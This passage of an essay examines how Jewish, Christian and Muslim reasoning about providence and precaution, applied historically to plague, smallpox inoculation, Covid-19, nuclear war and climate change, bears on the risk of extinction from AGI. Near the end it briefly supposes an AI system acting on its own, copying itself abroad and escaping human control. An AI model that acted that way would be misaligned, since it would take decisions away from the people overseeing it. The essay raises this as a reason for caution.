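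Riedener rejects any position between full caution and no caution. He was at first unsure whether Roser meant to disagree with him, but in the later book chapter he says that Roser does. He reads Roser as allowing Christians to take considerably fewer precautions against extinction than atheists do.

The two positions are closer than this suggests. Full caution about brakes means checking them properly and then driving, without rechecking them at every traffic light. A driver can therefore do all that due care requires and still leave a great deal to God. The trust Roser describes could apply after that point, for instance by letting a safety researcher go home at six and sleep. Gideon's story does not show that anyone may stop taking precautions earlier, because he reduced his army on God's instruction, and nobody has received a similar instruction to cut back on testing AI. Even with the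 smaller army, Gideon divided his men into three companies and attacked at night.

Roser's example of humanity's lifespan also applies better to the builders of AGI than to the people who want to restrain them. If it is for God to decide how long humanity lasts, people should be very reluctant to build a machine that might end it. This resembles Riedener's argument from pride.

### Who owes what

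The duty to build a parapet falls on the house owner, not on his guests or neighbours. People who build AI systems are in the owner's position, and (P4) is easiest to establish for them, because they can always refrain from releasing a system. They can be at fault under Maimonides' rule even if nobody has died yet, and under Aquinas's even if they meant well. They have this duty even if extinction is unlikely, so long as the danger is not far-fetched and they have not taken due care.

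The rabbis made officials answerable for hazards in public places. Moed Katan 5a includes road repair among their duties and says that if they neglect it and someone dies there, scripture treats them as if they had shed the blood. In a similar saying attributed to the caliph Umar, he feared that if a mule stumbled on a road in Iraq, God would ask him why he had not levelled it. By the same reasoning, a minister responsible for technology would find it hard to deny responsibility for the risks of AGI.

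Ordinary believers have a real duty to guard against the dangers of AI, but it leaves them discretion over how much to do. Leviticus 19:16 forbids standing by while a neighbour's blood is shed, and in Sanhedrin 73a the rabbis infer that someone who sees a person drowning must save him, hiring others to help if necessary. A nurse who volunteers at a food bank cannot point to a particular person whom AI endangers, and many other people need her money. In a hadith in Sahih Muslim, the Prophet tells anyone who sees a wrong to change it with his hand, or if he cannot, with his tongue, or if he cannot, with his heart. The nurse has no direct control over AI, but she can speak about it and vote. She might reasonably decide that her duty is to cast an informed vote and write an occasional letter about AI, and that she should spend the rest of her free time at the food bank.

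## How believers reasoned about plague, inoculation and Covid-19

In an epidemic, believers have to decide within days whether trust in God allows them to leave town, lock the door or take medicine. Jews, Christians and Muslims have all argued over this while people around them were dying. They had to apply premise (4) and the duty to guard life to real decisions, and in some cases we have figures for the results.

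### A caliph turns back

In 638 or 639 Umar, the second caliph, was on his way to Syria when his commanders met him at Sargh and told him that plague had broken out ahead. According to *Sahih al-Bukhari 5729*, a hadith narrated by the Prophet's cousin Abdullah ibn Abbas, he consulted the Muslims who had emigrated early from Mecca, and then the Medinans who had taken them in. In both groups, some told him not to abandon the purpose of his journey, and others told him not to lead the Prophet's companions into an epidemic. The elders of the Quraysh tribe then unanimously advised him to turn back, and he announced that he would ride home in the morning.

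Abu Ubayda, who commanded the army in Syria, asked whether Umar was running away from what God had decreed. Umar said he wished someone else had said it, and answered that yes, they were running from God's decree to God's decree. If Abu Ubayda took his camels into a valley with a green side and a dry side, God would have decreed whichever side he grazed them on, yet a herdsman who believes this still chooses the green side. After Umar had made up his mind, a companion who had been absent reported the Prophet's rule that people should not enter a land where they hear there is plague, or flee a land where it breaks out while they are there.

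Dols (1977), in *The Plague of 'Amwas 638 or 639CE*, puts the deaths among Muslim soldiers at about 25,000. Umar had earlier tried to save Abu Ubayda by calling him to Medina on urgent business, but the commander guessed the reason, refused to leave his men, and later died of the plague. According to Dols, Umar also ordered the army out of the infected area, which is hard to reconcile with the second half of the Prophet's rule.

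Dols describes two other principles that shaped the Muslim response. One held that plague was a mercy and a martyrdom for believers, and the other that it was not contagious, because disease came directly from God. Muslims argued about these principles for centuries. Some thought the plague in Syria was a punishment for drinking wine. Abu Musa al-Ash'ari, another companion, had a sick person in his house and sent his visitors away to the open spaces of the city. He believed that God had already fixed the hour of each person's death, so he concluded that nobody should blame a Muslim for fleeing, though a fatalist would use the same belief to argue for staying. In fourteenth-century Granada, the vizier and physician Ibn al-Khatib argued that experience had proved contagion, and that scholars must reinterpret any reported saying of the Prophet that seemed to contradict the evidence of the senses.

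Muslims often support Umar's view with a shorter story. In *Hadith 2517*, from al-Tirmidhi's collection, a man asks the Prophet whether to tie his camel and rely on God, or leave it loose and rely on God. "Tie it and rely," the Prophet answers. The chain of transmission is not strong, and al-Tirmidhi's own notes include the verdict *munkar*, which marks a report as unreliable, though the twentieth-century scholar al-Albani rated it fair. *Hadith on Tawakkul* (Elias, 2023) gives a parallel version from Ibn Hibban's collection, which another modern scholar also rated fair. The account of Umar at Sargh makes the same point and has much better support.

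### The Talmud on staying indoors

In the *Babylonian Talmud* (Bava Kamma 60), the rabbis teach that people should stay indoors when there is an epidemic in town. They cite Exodus 12:22, where Moses tells the Israelites to stay inside until morning on the night God strikes the firstborn of Egypt. They add other verses to show that the advice also holds by day, and for someone so frightened at home that he would rather go out and sit with other people. In a famine, they advise people to leave, as Abraham did when he went down to Egypt, even if the new place may also be dangerous.

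Rabbi Joseph teaches on the same page that being righteous does not guarantee God's protection. Once the Destroyer has permission to kill, he does not distinguish between righteous and wicked, and even begins with the righteous. Joseph wept over this, and Abaye consoled him by saying that God takes the righteous early to spare them worse. Rava said that Torah "protects and saves", but he kept his windows shut during an epidemic, so he evidently thought that doing so still mattered.

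Jewish Philosophy Place's *Plague in the City (Bava Kamma 60b)* (2020), a blog post from the first weeks of Covid-19, admires the Talmud's practical advice and concludes that plagues in the Talmud are random and meaningless. This conclusion goes too far, since the passage describes an angel who kills with permission. The rabbis believed that heaven had sent the plague and still gave advice about doors and windows.

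A rabbi who wanted to keep schools open could cite an exception on the same page. According to the page, nobody should enter a synagogue alone during an epidemic, because the Angel of Death keeps his tools there, but the warning does not apply where children are learning or ten men are praying. Later authorities did not treat the page as final, either. Moses Isserles, in sixteenth-century Krakow, ruled that people should flee a town when plague first breaks out, and he did so himself.

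### Luther in Wittenberg

Plague reached Wittenberg on 2 August 1527. Eight days later the Elector of Saxony ordered Martin Luther to leave for Jena, and the university moved there, but Luther stayed to care for the sick. By 19 August eighteen people had died, and the mayor's wife died almost in Luther's arms. He had two sick women in his house, and his wife was pregnant. During these months he finished a reply to the clergy of Breslau, who had asked whether a Christian may run away from a plague.

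Luther begins *Whether One May Flee From a Deadly Plague* with the people who oppose fleeing because they believe death is God's punishment for sin, which Christians should await in faith. He praises their courage but rejects the argument as a rule for everyone. By the same reasoning, he argues, nobody could escape from a burning house, swim after falling into deep water, see a doctor about a broken leg or come in from the cold, since God sends these evils too. Christians would even have to stop praying "deliver us from evil".

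Luther says that whether a person may flee a plague depends on who needs him. Pastors, mayors, judges and town physicians must stay unless they provide capable substitutes. Parents may not leave their children, and masters may not leave their servants without arranging care for them. Anyone else may go if enough people remain to nurse the sick. He says that someone who abandons a neighbour in need is a murderer in God's sight.

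Luther is just as severe about people who stay and take no care. They refuse medicine, visit infected houses for fun and say that God can protect them if he wants to. Luther calls this tempting God, and says those who infect others through carelessness are murderers many times over. He compares them to people who let a house fire spread through the city because God could save the city without water. He tells his readers to fumigate the house, take medicine and keep away from people who do not need them. If God wants to take him, Luther writes, God will find him, and he will have done what God expected of him.

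Luther thought that evil spirits spread the plague by poisoning the air, but his precautions were sensible. He went beyond the evidence when he claimed that experience proved God generally protects those who nurse the sick out of love. His chaplain's wife had caught the plague that autumn, and she and her baby had both died.

Fear of plague could also lead believers to commit crimes as precautions. During the Black Death, Christians in many towns killed Jews whom they accused of poisoning wells. The killers may have believed they were protecting life, but they had not examined the evidence. In 1348 Pope Clement VI condemned the accusation, pointing out that Jews were dying too and that the plague was raging where no Jews lived.

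### Inoculation in Boston and London

Smallpox came to Boston by ship in April 1721, and more than half the town caught it. Cotton Mather, a Puritan minister, wanted to try inoculation, in which a doctor put matter from a patient's sores into a cut on a healthy person's skin to cause a milder case. According to American Heritage's *1721 two hundred seventy five years ago*, Mather had learned of the method from Onesimus, an African he held as a slave, and from reports about Turkey in a British journal. Mather and his fellow ministers taught that epidemics were God's punishment, but he saw no contradiction in trying to prevent them.

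Partnership of Historic Bostons' *ANTI-VAXXERs and the smallpox debate of 1721* recounts that only one of the town's doctors, Zabdiel Boylston, was willing to risk inoculating people. On 26 June he inoculated his young son Thomas, an enslaved man named Jack, and Jack's son. None of the three was in a position to refuse, and all recovered. The outcry was immediate. One pamphlet argued that inoculation had no basis in natural or divine law, and in November somebody threw a lighted grenade into Mather's house, but it did not explode.

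Several leading ministers supported Boylston, and their chief opponent, William Douglass, was a physician, so the dispute was not between religion and medicine. Mather's father, Increase, was among the supporters and wrote that God had blessed the practice with the saving of many lives. Douglass asked the ministers how relying on a human invention fitted with submission to providence, but his main objection was that inoculated patients would infect other people. *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox*, an article of 1811, sides with him, pointing out that Boston's previous epidemic, nineteen years earlier, had spread slowly and killed fewer than 400 people. Douglass was right that inoculated patients were infectious. But smallpox was widespread in Boston weeks before Boylston began, so he cannot have caused the epidemic, though he may have made it worse.

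On 8 July 1722 the clergyman Edmund Massey preached *A sermon against the dangerous and sinful practice of inoculation* in London. His text was Job 2:7, where Satan strikes Job with boils, and he suggested that Satan had done something like inoculating Job. Massey taught that God sends disease to test faith or punish sin, and that fear of disease keeps people from vice. He therefore held that inoculation took over a decision that belonged to God. The sermon was popular enough for a Boston bookseller to reprint it in 1730.

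The old medical article *Variola, or Small-Pox* gives the usual reply, that Massey's argument would condemn all of medicine. That is true of his claim that disease is God's instrument. But a more careful opponent of inoculation could object that a doctor treats someone already ill, whereas an inoculator makes a healthy person ill and sometimes kills him. To answer that, Boylston needed to show that the people he inoculated were more likely to survive.

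The James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* collects Boylston's figures and those of James Jurin, the secretary of the Royal Society in London. When and Where in Boston's *Smallpox epidemic strikes Boston* gives rounder numbers for the epidemic of 1730.

| Place and date | Deaths among people infected naturally | Deaths among people inoculated |
|---|---|---|
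| Boston, 1721–22 | 844 of 5,759 (14.7%) | 6 of 282 (2.1%) |
| England, to 1726 | 2,848 of 22,151 (12.9%) | 13 of 624 (2.1%) |
| Boston, 1730 | nearly 500 of about 3,600 (about 14%) | 12 of nearly 400 (about 3%) |

These figures overstate the benefit of inoculation a little, because a person who refused it might never catch smallpox. Boston had about 10,600 inhabitants, so the chance of dying without inoculation was nearer 8 per cent than 15, which is still almost four times the rate among the inoculated. Critics at the time also complained that inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health, and so treated a healthier group. That bias could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap was large and appeared in both countries.

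By 1730 Douglass was offering inoculation to his own patients. Isaac Maddox, the Bishop of Worcester and first president of London's Smallpox Hospital, preached to raise money for it. *Mr. Ring, on Vaccination* reports Maddox's remark that time and experience had removed the early objections. Inoculation was still risky. Jonathan Edwards, the leading Calvinist theologian in America, had himself inoculated in 1758 and died of it.

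### Covid-19 and the yeshivas

In mid-March 2020 the Israeli government closed schools to slow the spread of Covid-19. Rabbi Chaim Kanievsky and Rabbi Gershon Edelstein, the most influential leaders of Israel's non-Hasidic Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews, told yeshivas and boys' schools to stay open. When a grandson asked Kanievsky on film whether the schools should close, he said no. The press reported that he considered cancelling Torah study more dangerous than the virus. He relied on the teaching that Torah protects, and urged people to avoid gossip and be humble. Nobody in Israel had yet died of the disease, so the danger still looked distant to many people.

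By the end of the month Kanievsky had reversed himself, ruling that people should pray alone instead of in groups of ten, and that anyone who broke the health rules was like a *rodef*, a pursuer who threatens someone's life and whom bystanders must stop. On 2 April the government sealed off Bnei Brak, the mostly Haredi city where he lived. That autumn, though, he told schools to reopen against government orders. He caught the virus in October and recovered, as most infected people his age did. He later supported vaccination.

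Haredi communities suffered badly from Covid-19. In late 2020, Katherine Gaskell and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine tested about 1,200 members of a strictly Orthodox community in Britain and found antibodies in 64 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent of people nationally and 11 per cent in London. In Israel, Haredim are about an eighth of the population, but officials attributed around 40 per cent of new infections to them at one point that autumn. Newspapers reported in early 2021 that Haredim over 65 had died of Covid-19 at more than three times the national rate for that age.

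These numbers do not show how much harm the open yeshivas did. Haredi families in Israel have six or seven children on average, and Bnei Brak is the country's most crowded city. Many Haredim are poor, and many avoid television and the internet, where other Israelis were getting health advice. People had also gathered for Purim a few days before the schools closed. The British community had a similar outcome without Israeli orders, which suggests that large households and busy communal life would have caused many infections anyway. But schools bring children from many crowded homes together, so keeping them open can hardly have helped.

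The figures are evidence against the idea that a community devoted to Torah will be safer from infection than its neighbours. They do not refute the claim that even more people would have died without Torah study, because that claim is compatible with any infection rate. But anyone who makes it has also given up the main reason for keeping the schools open, since a rabbi cannot conclude that a classroom is safe from a protection nobody can detect.

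### Churches and mosques

Some Christians relied on God's protection in a similar way. On 22 March 2020 Bishop Gerald Glenn preached to his congregation near Richmond, Virginia, although health officials were advising against gatherings. He told them he firmly believed that God was larger than the virus. He died of Covid-19 three weeks later, and his daughter urged people to stay at home. One death proves little about faith or risk, and many cautious people died that month. But any Christian can share Glenn's belief that God is larger than a virus without concluding that the church should have met.

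Other Christians turned to Luther. Christianity Today republished his letter in May 2020, and a writer at Patheos noted how many had consulted it. They could find support in Luther for very different policies. His advice to avoid places where nobody needs you could justify closing churches, but he also kept holding daily services during the plague in Wittenberg.

Radio Islam's *Umar RA and the Plaque in the Levant (Shaam)* (2020) retold the story of Umar in a South African newsletter on 23 March, the day the country's president announced a lockdown. Some Muslims there asked a court to let them keep praying together in mosques, but it refused in April. Saudi Arabia, which had already barred foreign pilgrims from Mecca, limited that summer's hajj to a small number of people living in the kingdom. Nearly two and a half million people had attended the year before.

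### How far the comparison with AGI goes

Umar, Luther and Increase Mather all believed that God governed the diseases they faced and that precautions were among the means he used. Their opponents usually lost the argument eventually. The record may exaggerate how easily they lost, because later generations had more reason to preserve and reprint the arguments of people who turned out to be right about medicine. Still, it is hard to find a religious community that refused precautions for long once it could see that they worked.

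In an epidemic, people can see fairly soon whether precautions work. Kanievsky changed his mind in about two weeks, and Boston's doctors had the inoculation figures from 1721 when smallpox returned nine years later. Nobody could learn from an extinction in this way, so believers who want figures showing that precautions against AGI work before they act are asking for evidence that nobody could collect.

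None of these disputes tests premise (2), that God will not let anything destroy humanity. People argued about whether they or their town would die, and they knew that earlier plagues had left survivors. However, Agnolo di Tura, a chronicler in Siena who buried five of his children during the Black Death, wrote that everyone believed it was the end of the world. They were wrong, but humanity's survival of a disease that killed perhaps a third of Europe is weak evidence that people would survive a machine that could hunt for those still alive.

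AGI also differs from plague because people are building it. Abu Ubayda and the Christians who refused to flee thought that God had sent the plague and that avoiding it might therefore be disobedience. This reasoning has little force against a request to stop building AGI, since a company that delays a dangerous system is not fleeing something God has sent.

The inoculation dispute is more awkward for people who want AI development to slow down. Boylston gave healthy people a dangerous disease to prevent a worse one, and the preachers who told him to leave the matter to God were mistaken. Engineers who hope that AGI will cure cancer could say they are in his position. But people in Africa and Turkey had long used inoculation, so Boylston had some evidence that it was safe. He also began with three people, and if he had been wrong, the rest of Boston could have stopped him.

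Umar could turn back because Medina was free of plague, and Isserles could flee Krakow because there were healthy towns to flee to. If AGI threatened everyone, there would be nowhere safe to go once it had been released, so people would have to choose the safer course before then. Luther's rule about leaving applies at any scale, because it depends on whether others are doing the work. He says a man may go home from a fire if enough neighbours are putting it out, but otherwise he has to help.

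## How believers reasoned about nuclear war and climate change

People cause nuclear war and climate change, unlike the plague in Wittenberg, and both could harm every country on earth. Arguments about them are therefore closer to arguments about artificial general intelligence than those about the plague. Believers had to decide whether God would let human beings harm themselves on this scale, which premise (2) denies.

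### Kaufman's case against providence

Gordon Kaufman, a Harvard theologian who grew up as a Mennonite, took up the question in *Nuclear Eschatology and the Study of Religion* (1983), his presidential address to the American Academy of Religion. ("Eschatology" is teaching about the end of history.) He developed his ideas in *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985). Kaufman begins the book in the Peace Park at Hiroshima, a city that people rebuilt, and warns that after another nuclear war there might be nobody left to rebuild anything. In outline, he argues as follows:

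(K1) Human beings can now end human history by themselves.

(K2) Christians have traditionally believed that God alone decides how history ends.

(K3) People who believe this will think either that God won't allow a nuclear holocaust or that he is ultimately responsible if one happens.

(K4) Both thoughts keep them from taking full responsibility for a danger that human beings alone created.

(K5) So Christians need a different idea of God.

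James (2025), in *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On*, emphasises the first thought in (K3). He compares it to films in which a few people survive the catastrophe and start again, so that the audience never has to imagine a world without people. Soneson (2013), in *The Legacy of Gordon Kaufman*, emphasises the second.

Kaufman kept the word "God" but changed its meaning. In 1985 he used it mainly to remind people that their powers are limited and their values open to question, and by 1993 he identified God with the creativity at work in the universe. Soneson explains that Kaufman judged religious ideas by whether they help people to live responsibly. For Kaufman, an idea that makes people careless is bad, whether or not anyone can show that it is false. A believer who thinks that God governs history, however people respond to that fact, cannot accept this reasoning and would want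 to correct the carelessness while keeping the doctrine.

(K3) also leaves out Calvin's view that people are guilty of the harm they do even if God has decreed it. American Protestants reasoned in a similar way about war. Religion Online's *Nuclear Absolutism and the Quest for Certainty* describes a commission of theologians under Robert Calhoun, which in 1944 judged the Second World War to be partly a natural fact, partly an act of God and partly the direct result of sin. The commission asked Christians both to confess their part in the war and to do what was necessary to win it.

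James, a Presbyterian pastor who has written a book about Kaufman, likewise objects that Kaufman treats divine and human action as rivals. He prefers the theologian Kathryn Tanner's view that God's action gives people the power to act. James also thinks Kaufman's later work undermined his alarm, because creativity would go on producing beauty and value after humans were gone. If our species was always going to pass away, nuclear suicide looks less different from a meteor strike. Kaufman was writing about responsibility, though, and people would be to blame for a nuclear war but not for a meteor strike.

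The two also disagree about whether urgency helps. Kaufman would not consider a life after death because he thought hoping for one would make people less determined to prevent the catastrophe. James thinks people face a possible calamity better if they are calm and confident that good will triumph in the end. Both claims are about how believers behave, and the Cold War provides examples that support each.

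Christianity Today's *One Cheer for Carl Sagan* supports Kaufman. It describes a Christian speaker who said that believers need not fear nuclear destruction, because God is in control and the Bible shows that the world will not end that way. John Piper, a Baptist pastor in Minneapolis, fits Kaufman's view less well. In Desiring God's *Noahic Covenant and Nuclear War*, written while the Soviet Union still existed, Piper concludes from the promise to Noah that God will not allow a nuclear holocaust that leaves only a few people to start over. This is the consolation Kaufman feared, and it goes further than the promise of survival in (2). Yet Piper also says that Christians must do their part to prevent nuclear war and must not share in the indiscriminate killing of people made in God's image. He warns readers not to try to hasten Christ's return by making war. So a person can hold the belief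 Kaufman thought dangerous without becoming passive, though the Christianity Today speaker shows that it can also encourage complacency.

### The American bishops

The Catholic bishops of the United States kept their belief in providence while accepting that nuclear war could threaten the created order. *The Challenge of Peace*, the pastoral letter that the National Conference of Catholic Bishops adopted in 1983 by 238 votes to 9, describes their generation as the first since Genesis with the power to do this. It quotes John Paul II, who said at Hiroshima that humanity could now survive only through "a conscious choice" and "a deliberate policy".

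In a passage about rethinking nuclear strategy, the bishops ask Americans to open themselves to God's providential care because it calls people to recognise their responsibility for one another across political divisions. The bishops therefore treat God's care as a reason to negotiate with the Soviet Union, whereas Kaufman expected belief in it to make people leave the matter to God.

The bishops take the same approach to hope. "Hope sustains one's capacity to live with danger without being overwhelmed by it," they write, and they describe it as the will to struggle against obstacles that seem insuperable. Like trust as the Hazon Ish understood it, this hope is not a prediction, so a person who thinks nuclear war or extinction by AI is quite likely can still have it. The bishops say they share their people's terror and do not intend to exploit it.

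The letter condemns any attack on cities, even in retaliation, and any first use of nuclear weapons. The bishops found deterrence harder to judge, because a country that gives up its weapons may invite an attack, and they accepted it on three conditions. A government may keep nuclear weapons only to stop others from using theirs, so it may not plan to win a nuclear war. It should have enough weapons to deter and not seek superiority. It must also treat deterrence as a step towards disarmament and judge every new weapon by whether it makes disarmament more likely.

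American officials assured the bishops that the United States did not target civilians as such. The bishops were not satisfied, because they had learned that the American war plan listed 60 military targets in Moscow alone. They thought it perverse to justify killing a million people "indirectly" because they lived near a military target. Their reasoning draws on the doctrine of double effect, which Riedener applies to AI.

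According to the letter, Catholics must also accept the principle that nobody may intentionally kill innocent people. They must take seriously the bishops' judgement that NATO should renounce first use of nuclear weapons, but they may disagree with it because it depends on facts that could change. The bishops admit that some of them thought deterrence should be condemned outright.

The nuclear powers did not meet the third condition. America, a Jesuit magazine, reports that they made deterrence permanent instead of moving towards disarmament, and that Benedict XVI in 2006 called this reliance on deterrence "baneful" and "completely fallacious". In 2017 Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use. The bishops had set no deadline for governments to meet the condition, and a religious body that approved building AGI on condition that it was safe could easily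 make the same mistake.

### "Red or dead" and *Confronting Omnicide*

Orthodox rabbis had argued about nuclear war twenty years before the bishops did. *Up and Atom* (Grossman, 2022) quotes the exchange, which began in 1962 when Rabbi Maurice Lamm asked whether Jews should prefer Soviet rule or death if those were the only choices. Lamm answered that a Jew may give up everything he has for peace, but not what he is. He thought a Communist world would destroy Judaism, and he was prepared to risk nuclear war to prevent that.

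Rabbi Immanuel Jakobovits, later Britain's Chief Rabbi, argued that Jewish law permits killing in self-defence but does not let a householder blow up the house with himself and the robber inside. He held that if the only choice was between mutual destruction and surrender, only surrender was morally defensible. The philosopher Michael Wyschogrod pointed out that martyrs die expecting other Jews to live on, which nobody could expect after a nuclear war. Rabbi Shlomo Brody, who describes the debate in Tablet, adds that Rabbi J. David Bleich later cited a Talmudic rule against wars that kill more than a sixth of the world's population. A sixth today would be nearly 1.4 billion people, so the rule would also forbid wars that fell far short of causing extinction.

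The rabbis also disagreed about nuclear threats. Jakobovits wrote that if nobody may use the bomb, the threat to use it "would naturally have to be abandoned". Brody says Jakobovits still accepted owning the bomb as a deterrent, which does not fit that sentence. Grossman thinks the argument fails anyway, because an enemy can never be sure that the other side will follow Jakobovits rather than Lamm.

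In the passages Grossman quotes, the two men disagree about whether anything justifies risking human extinction, and neither says that God would intervene. The same disagreement arises over AI when people say that a democracy must build AGI before a dictatorship does, whatever the danger. Wyschogrod's reply applies to their argument too, because human extinction would also end democracy.

*Confronting Omnicide* (Landes 1991) collects essays by fifteen Jewish thinkers ("omnicide" means killing everyone). Jakobovits and Bleich contributed, as did Edward Teller, the main designer of the hydrogen bomb and a lifelong supporter of American nuclear superiority. Other contributors wrote on survival and regeneration in the Hebrew Bible, a theology of fear, and the ban on wanton destruction, which the rabbis derived from a law against cutting down fruit trees in a siege. Rabbi Walter Wurzburger, another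 contributor, warned in 1991 that keeping nuclear weapons as a deterrent would make their use more likely.

Landes, the editor, later defended a kind of worry in *Judaism’s Lessons for a Nuclear Age*, an article on nuclear energy. He observes that keeping kosher takes obsessiveness, a little paranoia and a great deal of suspicion about what one buys, and he recommends the same attitude to reactors, with independent international inspectors. An observant Jew can be this careful, for example when checking an egg for blood spots, without being anxious.

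### Preachers who expected the war

Some American preachers thought that scripture had foretold nuclear war. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) was the best-selling American non-fiction book of its decade. Lindsey connected nuclear weapons with Zechariah 14:12, where the flesh of Jerusalem's enemies rots while they are still standing. Jerry Falwell, the Baptist preacher who founded the Moral Majority, published the booklet *Nuclear War and the Second Coming of Jesus Christ* in 1983. Both taught that Christ would take believers off the earth before the worst of it, in an event called the rapture. A Christian who accepts this has a reason not to fear for herself, but the command to guard life also covers the neighbours who would be left behind.

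*Apocalyptic and the Peace Movement* (1986) sorts religious groups by whether they thought a nuclear holocaust could be part of God's plan. Their answers did not by themselves determine what they wanted governments to do. Lindsey and Falwell both wanted the United States to have more weapons, not to stand aside while prophecy came true, and Falwell campaigned against the nuclear freeze movement. They therefore believed in precautions, though they disagreed with the bishops about which ones would help.

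The historian Paul Boyer's *When Time Shall Be No More* (1992) cites a 1984 poll in which 39 per cent of Americans said that biblical passages about the earth's destruction by fire refer to nuclear war. Ronald Reagan had talked about Armageddon since he was governor of California, and a journalist asked him about it in a presidential debate that year. He answered that nobody knew whether it was a thousand years away or the day after tomorrow, and that he had never said the country should plan for it.

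Critics feared that a president with such beliefs might be readier to start a nuclear war, but Reagan's record does not support this. He greatly increased military spending in his first term, but he also said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and in 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of missiles. Prophecy preaching probably helped build public support for rearmament, but there is little evidence that it changed any decision about using the weapons.

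### God's promise and the climate

In March 2009 John Shimkus, a Republican congressman from Illinois, read God's promise to Noah at a congressional hearing on climate change. He said the earth would end only when God declared its time to be over, and that "Man will not destroy this earth." James Inhofe, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, cited Genesis 8:22 in a radio interview in 2012 and said "God's still up there". He called it arrogant to think that humans could change what God does in the climate.

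Shimkus asserts premise (2), which does not rule out floods, droughts and crop failures that kill millions. Inhofe instead denies that human beings can affect the climate at all, which Genesis does not say. The verse promises that summer and winter will not cease, and a warmer world would still have both.

Genesis also shows that the verse guarantees little to any one region. In 45:6, Joseph tells his brothers that there will be five more years with neither ploughing nor harvest. This famine comes after the promise to Noah and reaches well beyond Egypt. God warns of it in Pharaoh's dreams, and Joseph responds by storing a fifth of the grain from the good years, although he believes that God sent both the famine and the warning.

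Christianity Today has reported on Ayetoro, a Christian settlement on the Nigerian coast whose members pray as the sea advances. God's promise that no flood would destroy the earth does not guarantee that Ayetoro will survive.

In 2006, 86 evangelical leaders signed the Evangelical Climate Initiative, which said that humans were causing climate change, that the poor would suffer most, and that love of neighbour required Christians to act. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian, argues that God gave people free will and that they live with the consequences of how they use it. The Cornwall Alliance, an evangelical group that opposed the initiative, declared in 2009 that God's design and providence had made the earth's systems robust and self-correcting. The Alliance drew a claim about the physical world from God's character, and measurements can test that claim, unlike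 a promise about the end of history.

Pope Francis wrote in his encyclical *Laudato Si'* (2015) that "Doomsday predictions can no longer be met with irony or disdain." He added that all is not lost, because people are capable of the worst but can also choose good again. In *Laudate Deum* (2023) he complained of dismissive opinions about climate change, even within the Catholic Church.

Few Americans take the religious argument as far as Inhofe did. In a 2016 survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, about 15 per cent agreed that people cannot be causing global warming because God controls the climate. About 11 per cent agreed that nobody needs to worry about global warming because the end times are coming.

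Pew Research Center surveyed more than 10,000 American adults in April 2022 and found that many more expected the end than drew that conclusion from it. The share who thought that humanity was living in the end times varied by group:

| Group | Living in the end times |
|---|---|
| Historically Black Protestant churches | 76% |
| Evangelical Protestants | 63% |
| Mainline Protestants | 31% |
| Catholics | 27% |
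| All adults | 39% |

Among people who believed they were living in the end times, 51 per cent called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62 per cent of those who rejected that belief. Only about a third of evangelicals called it that serious. Black Protestants were much more concerned than evangelicals, although more of them believed in the end times. Pew concluded that political party explained people's views better than religion did. A 2023 survey by the Public Religion Research Institute found a similar division: 31 per cent of white evangelicals said that human activity is the main cause of climate change, compared with 61 per cent of all Americans. A politician who quotes Genesis may therefore be giving a religious reason for a view that he holds on other grounds, and the same could happen with AI if it becomes a party issue.

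### How close the two dangers are to AI

| | Nuclear war | Climate change | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | A few governments | Nearly everyone, in very unequal amounts | A few companies and the governments that permit them, and perhaps the machine itself |
| Whether it could kill everyone | Possibly, but most studies expect survivors | Very unlikely by itself | Disputed |
| What record there is | Two destroyed cities and several false alarms | More than a century of measurements | Smaller incidents with weaker systems |
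| What an ordinary believer can do | Vote and campaign | Vote, campaign and burn less fuel | Vote and campaign |

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a thousand from nuclear war, one in a thousand from climate change, and one in ten from unaligned AI. These are his own judgements, but if their order is right, premise (2) matters more for AI than for the other two, because most deaths from nuclear war or climate change would come in disasters that leave survivors.

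Nuclear war, like AGI, has few precedents. Modern Diplomacy's *On A Darkling Plain* (2025) argues that nobody can scientifically calculate the probability of nuclear war, because no genuine case of such a war has ever happened. People have still learned from near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Wohlever Sánchez thinks humanity has survived partly because people built systems to catch such mistakes. A believer may thank God for Petrov and also see the incident as a reason to train more officers like him.

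Wohlever Sánchez argues that since Christians cared about preventing nuclear destruction, they have reason to care about rogue AI unless the two cases differ in some relevant way. The comparison holds for the central religious question, because people create the danger in both cases. Anyone who thinks the promise to Noah makes work on AI safety unnecessary should be ready to say the same about treaties that limit nuclear weapons.

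Nuclear weapons differ from AI in that nobody wants a nuclear war. Governments have kept their weapons unused for eighty years, and the bishops could accept possessing them while condemning their use. Companies build AI systems to run them, so that compromise would hardly work for AI. In this respect AI is more like fossil fuels, which also benefited the people who burned them.

The more serious difference is that an AI system might act by itself, choosing targets or copying itself to another country, which a warhead cannot do. John Paul II could say that survival depended on a conscious human choice because people would still be making the choices the next day. An AI system that escaped control might take later choices away from them. Deterrence would also be less useful, since it works on leaders who fear for their cities, and an AI system may not fear losing anything.

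An AI's ability to act on its own does not relieve its builders of blame. Under Exodus 21:28–29, if an ox with no history of goring kills someone, its owner loses the animal but is not liable. If the ox has gored before and the owner ignored a warning and did not keep it in, he is answerable for the death, even though the ox acted by itself. Kaufman's insistence on human responsibility therefore applies to machines as well as bombs, and a believer can accept it without giving up providence.

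For the ordinary believer, AI is more like nuclear war than climate change. A churchgoer can insulate her house and burn less gas, but her influence over AI is mostly political. According to Jewish Journal, religious and secular groups together persuaded Congress in 2005 to stop funding the "bunker buster", a nuclear weapon designed to destroy underground targets, but thousands of other nuclear weapons remained in place.

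## What religious leaders and believers say about AI catastrophe

During the Cold War, bishops and rabbis argued openly about whether anything could justify risking human extinction. Few religious leaders have debated that question about AI. Most who have spoken about AI since 2023 worry about human dignity or young people's souls, and those who mention extinction usually do so briefly.

### Two documents from Rome

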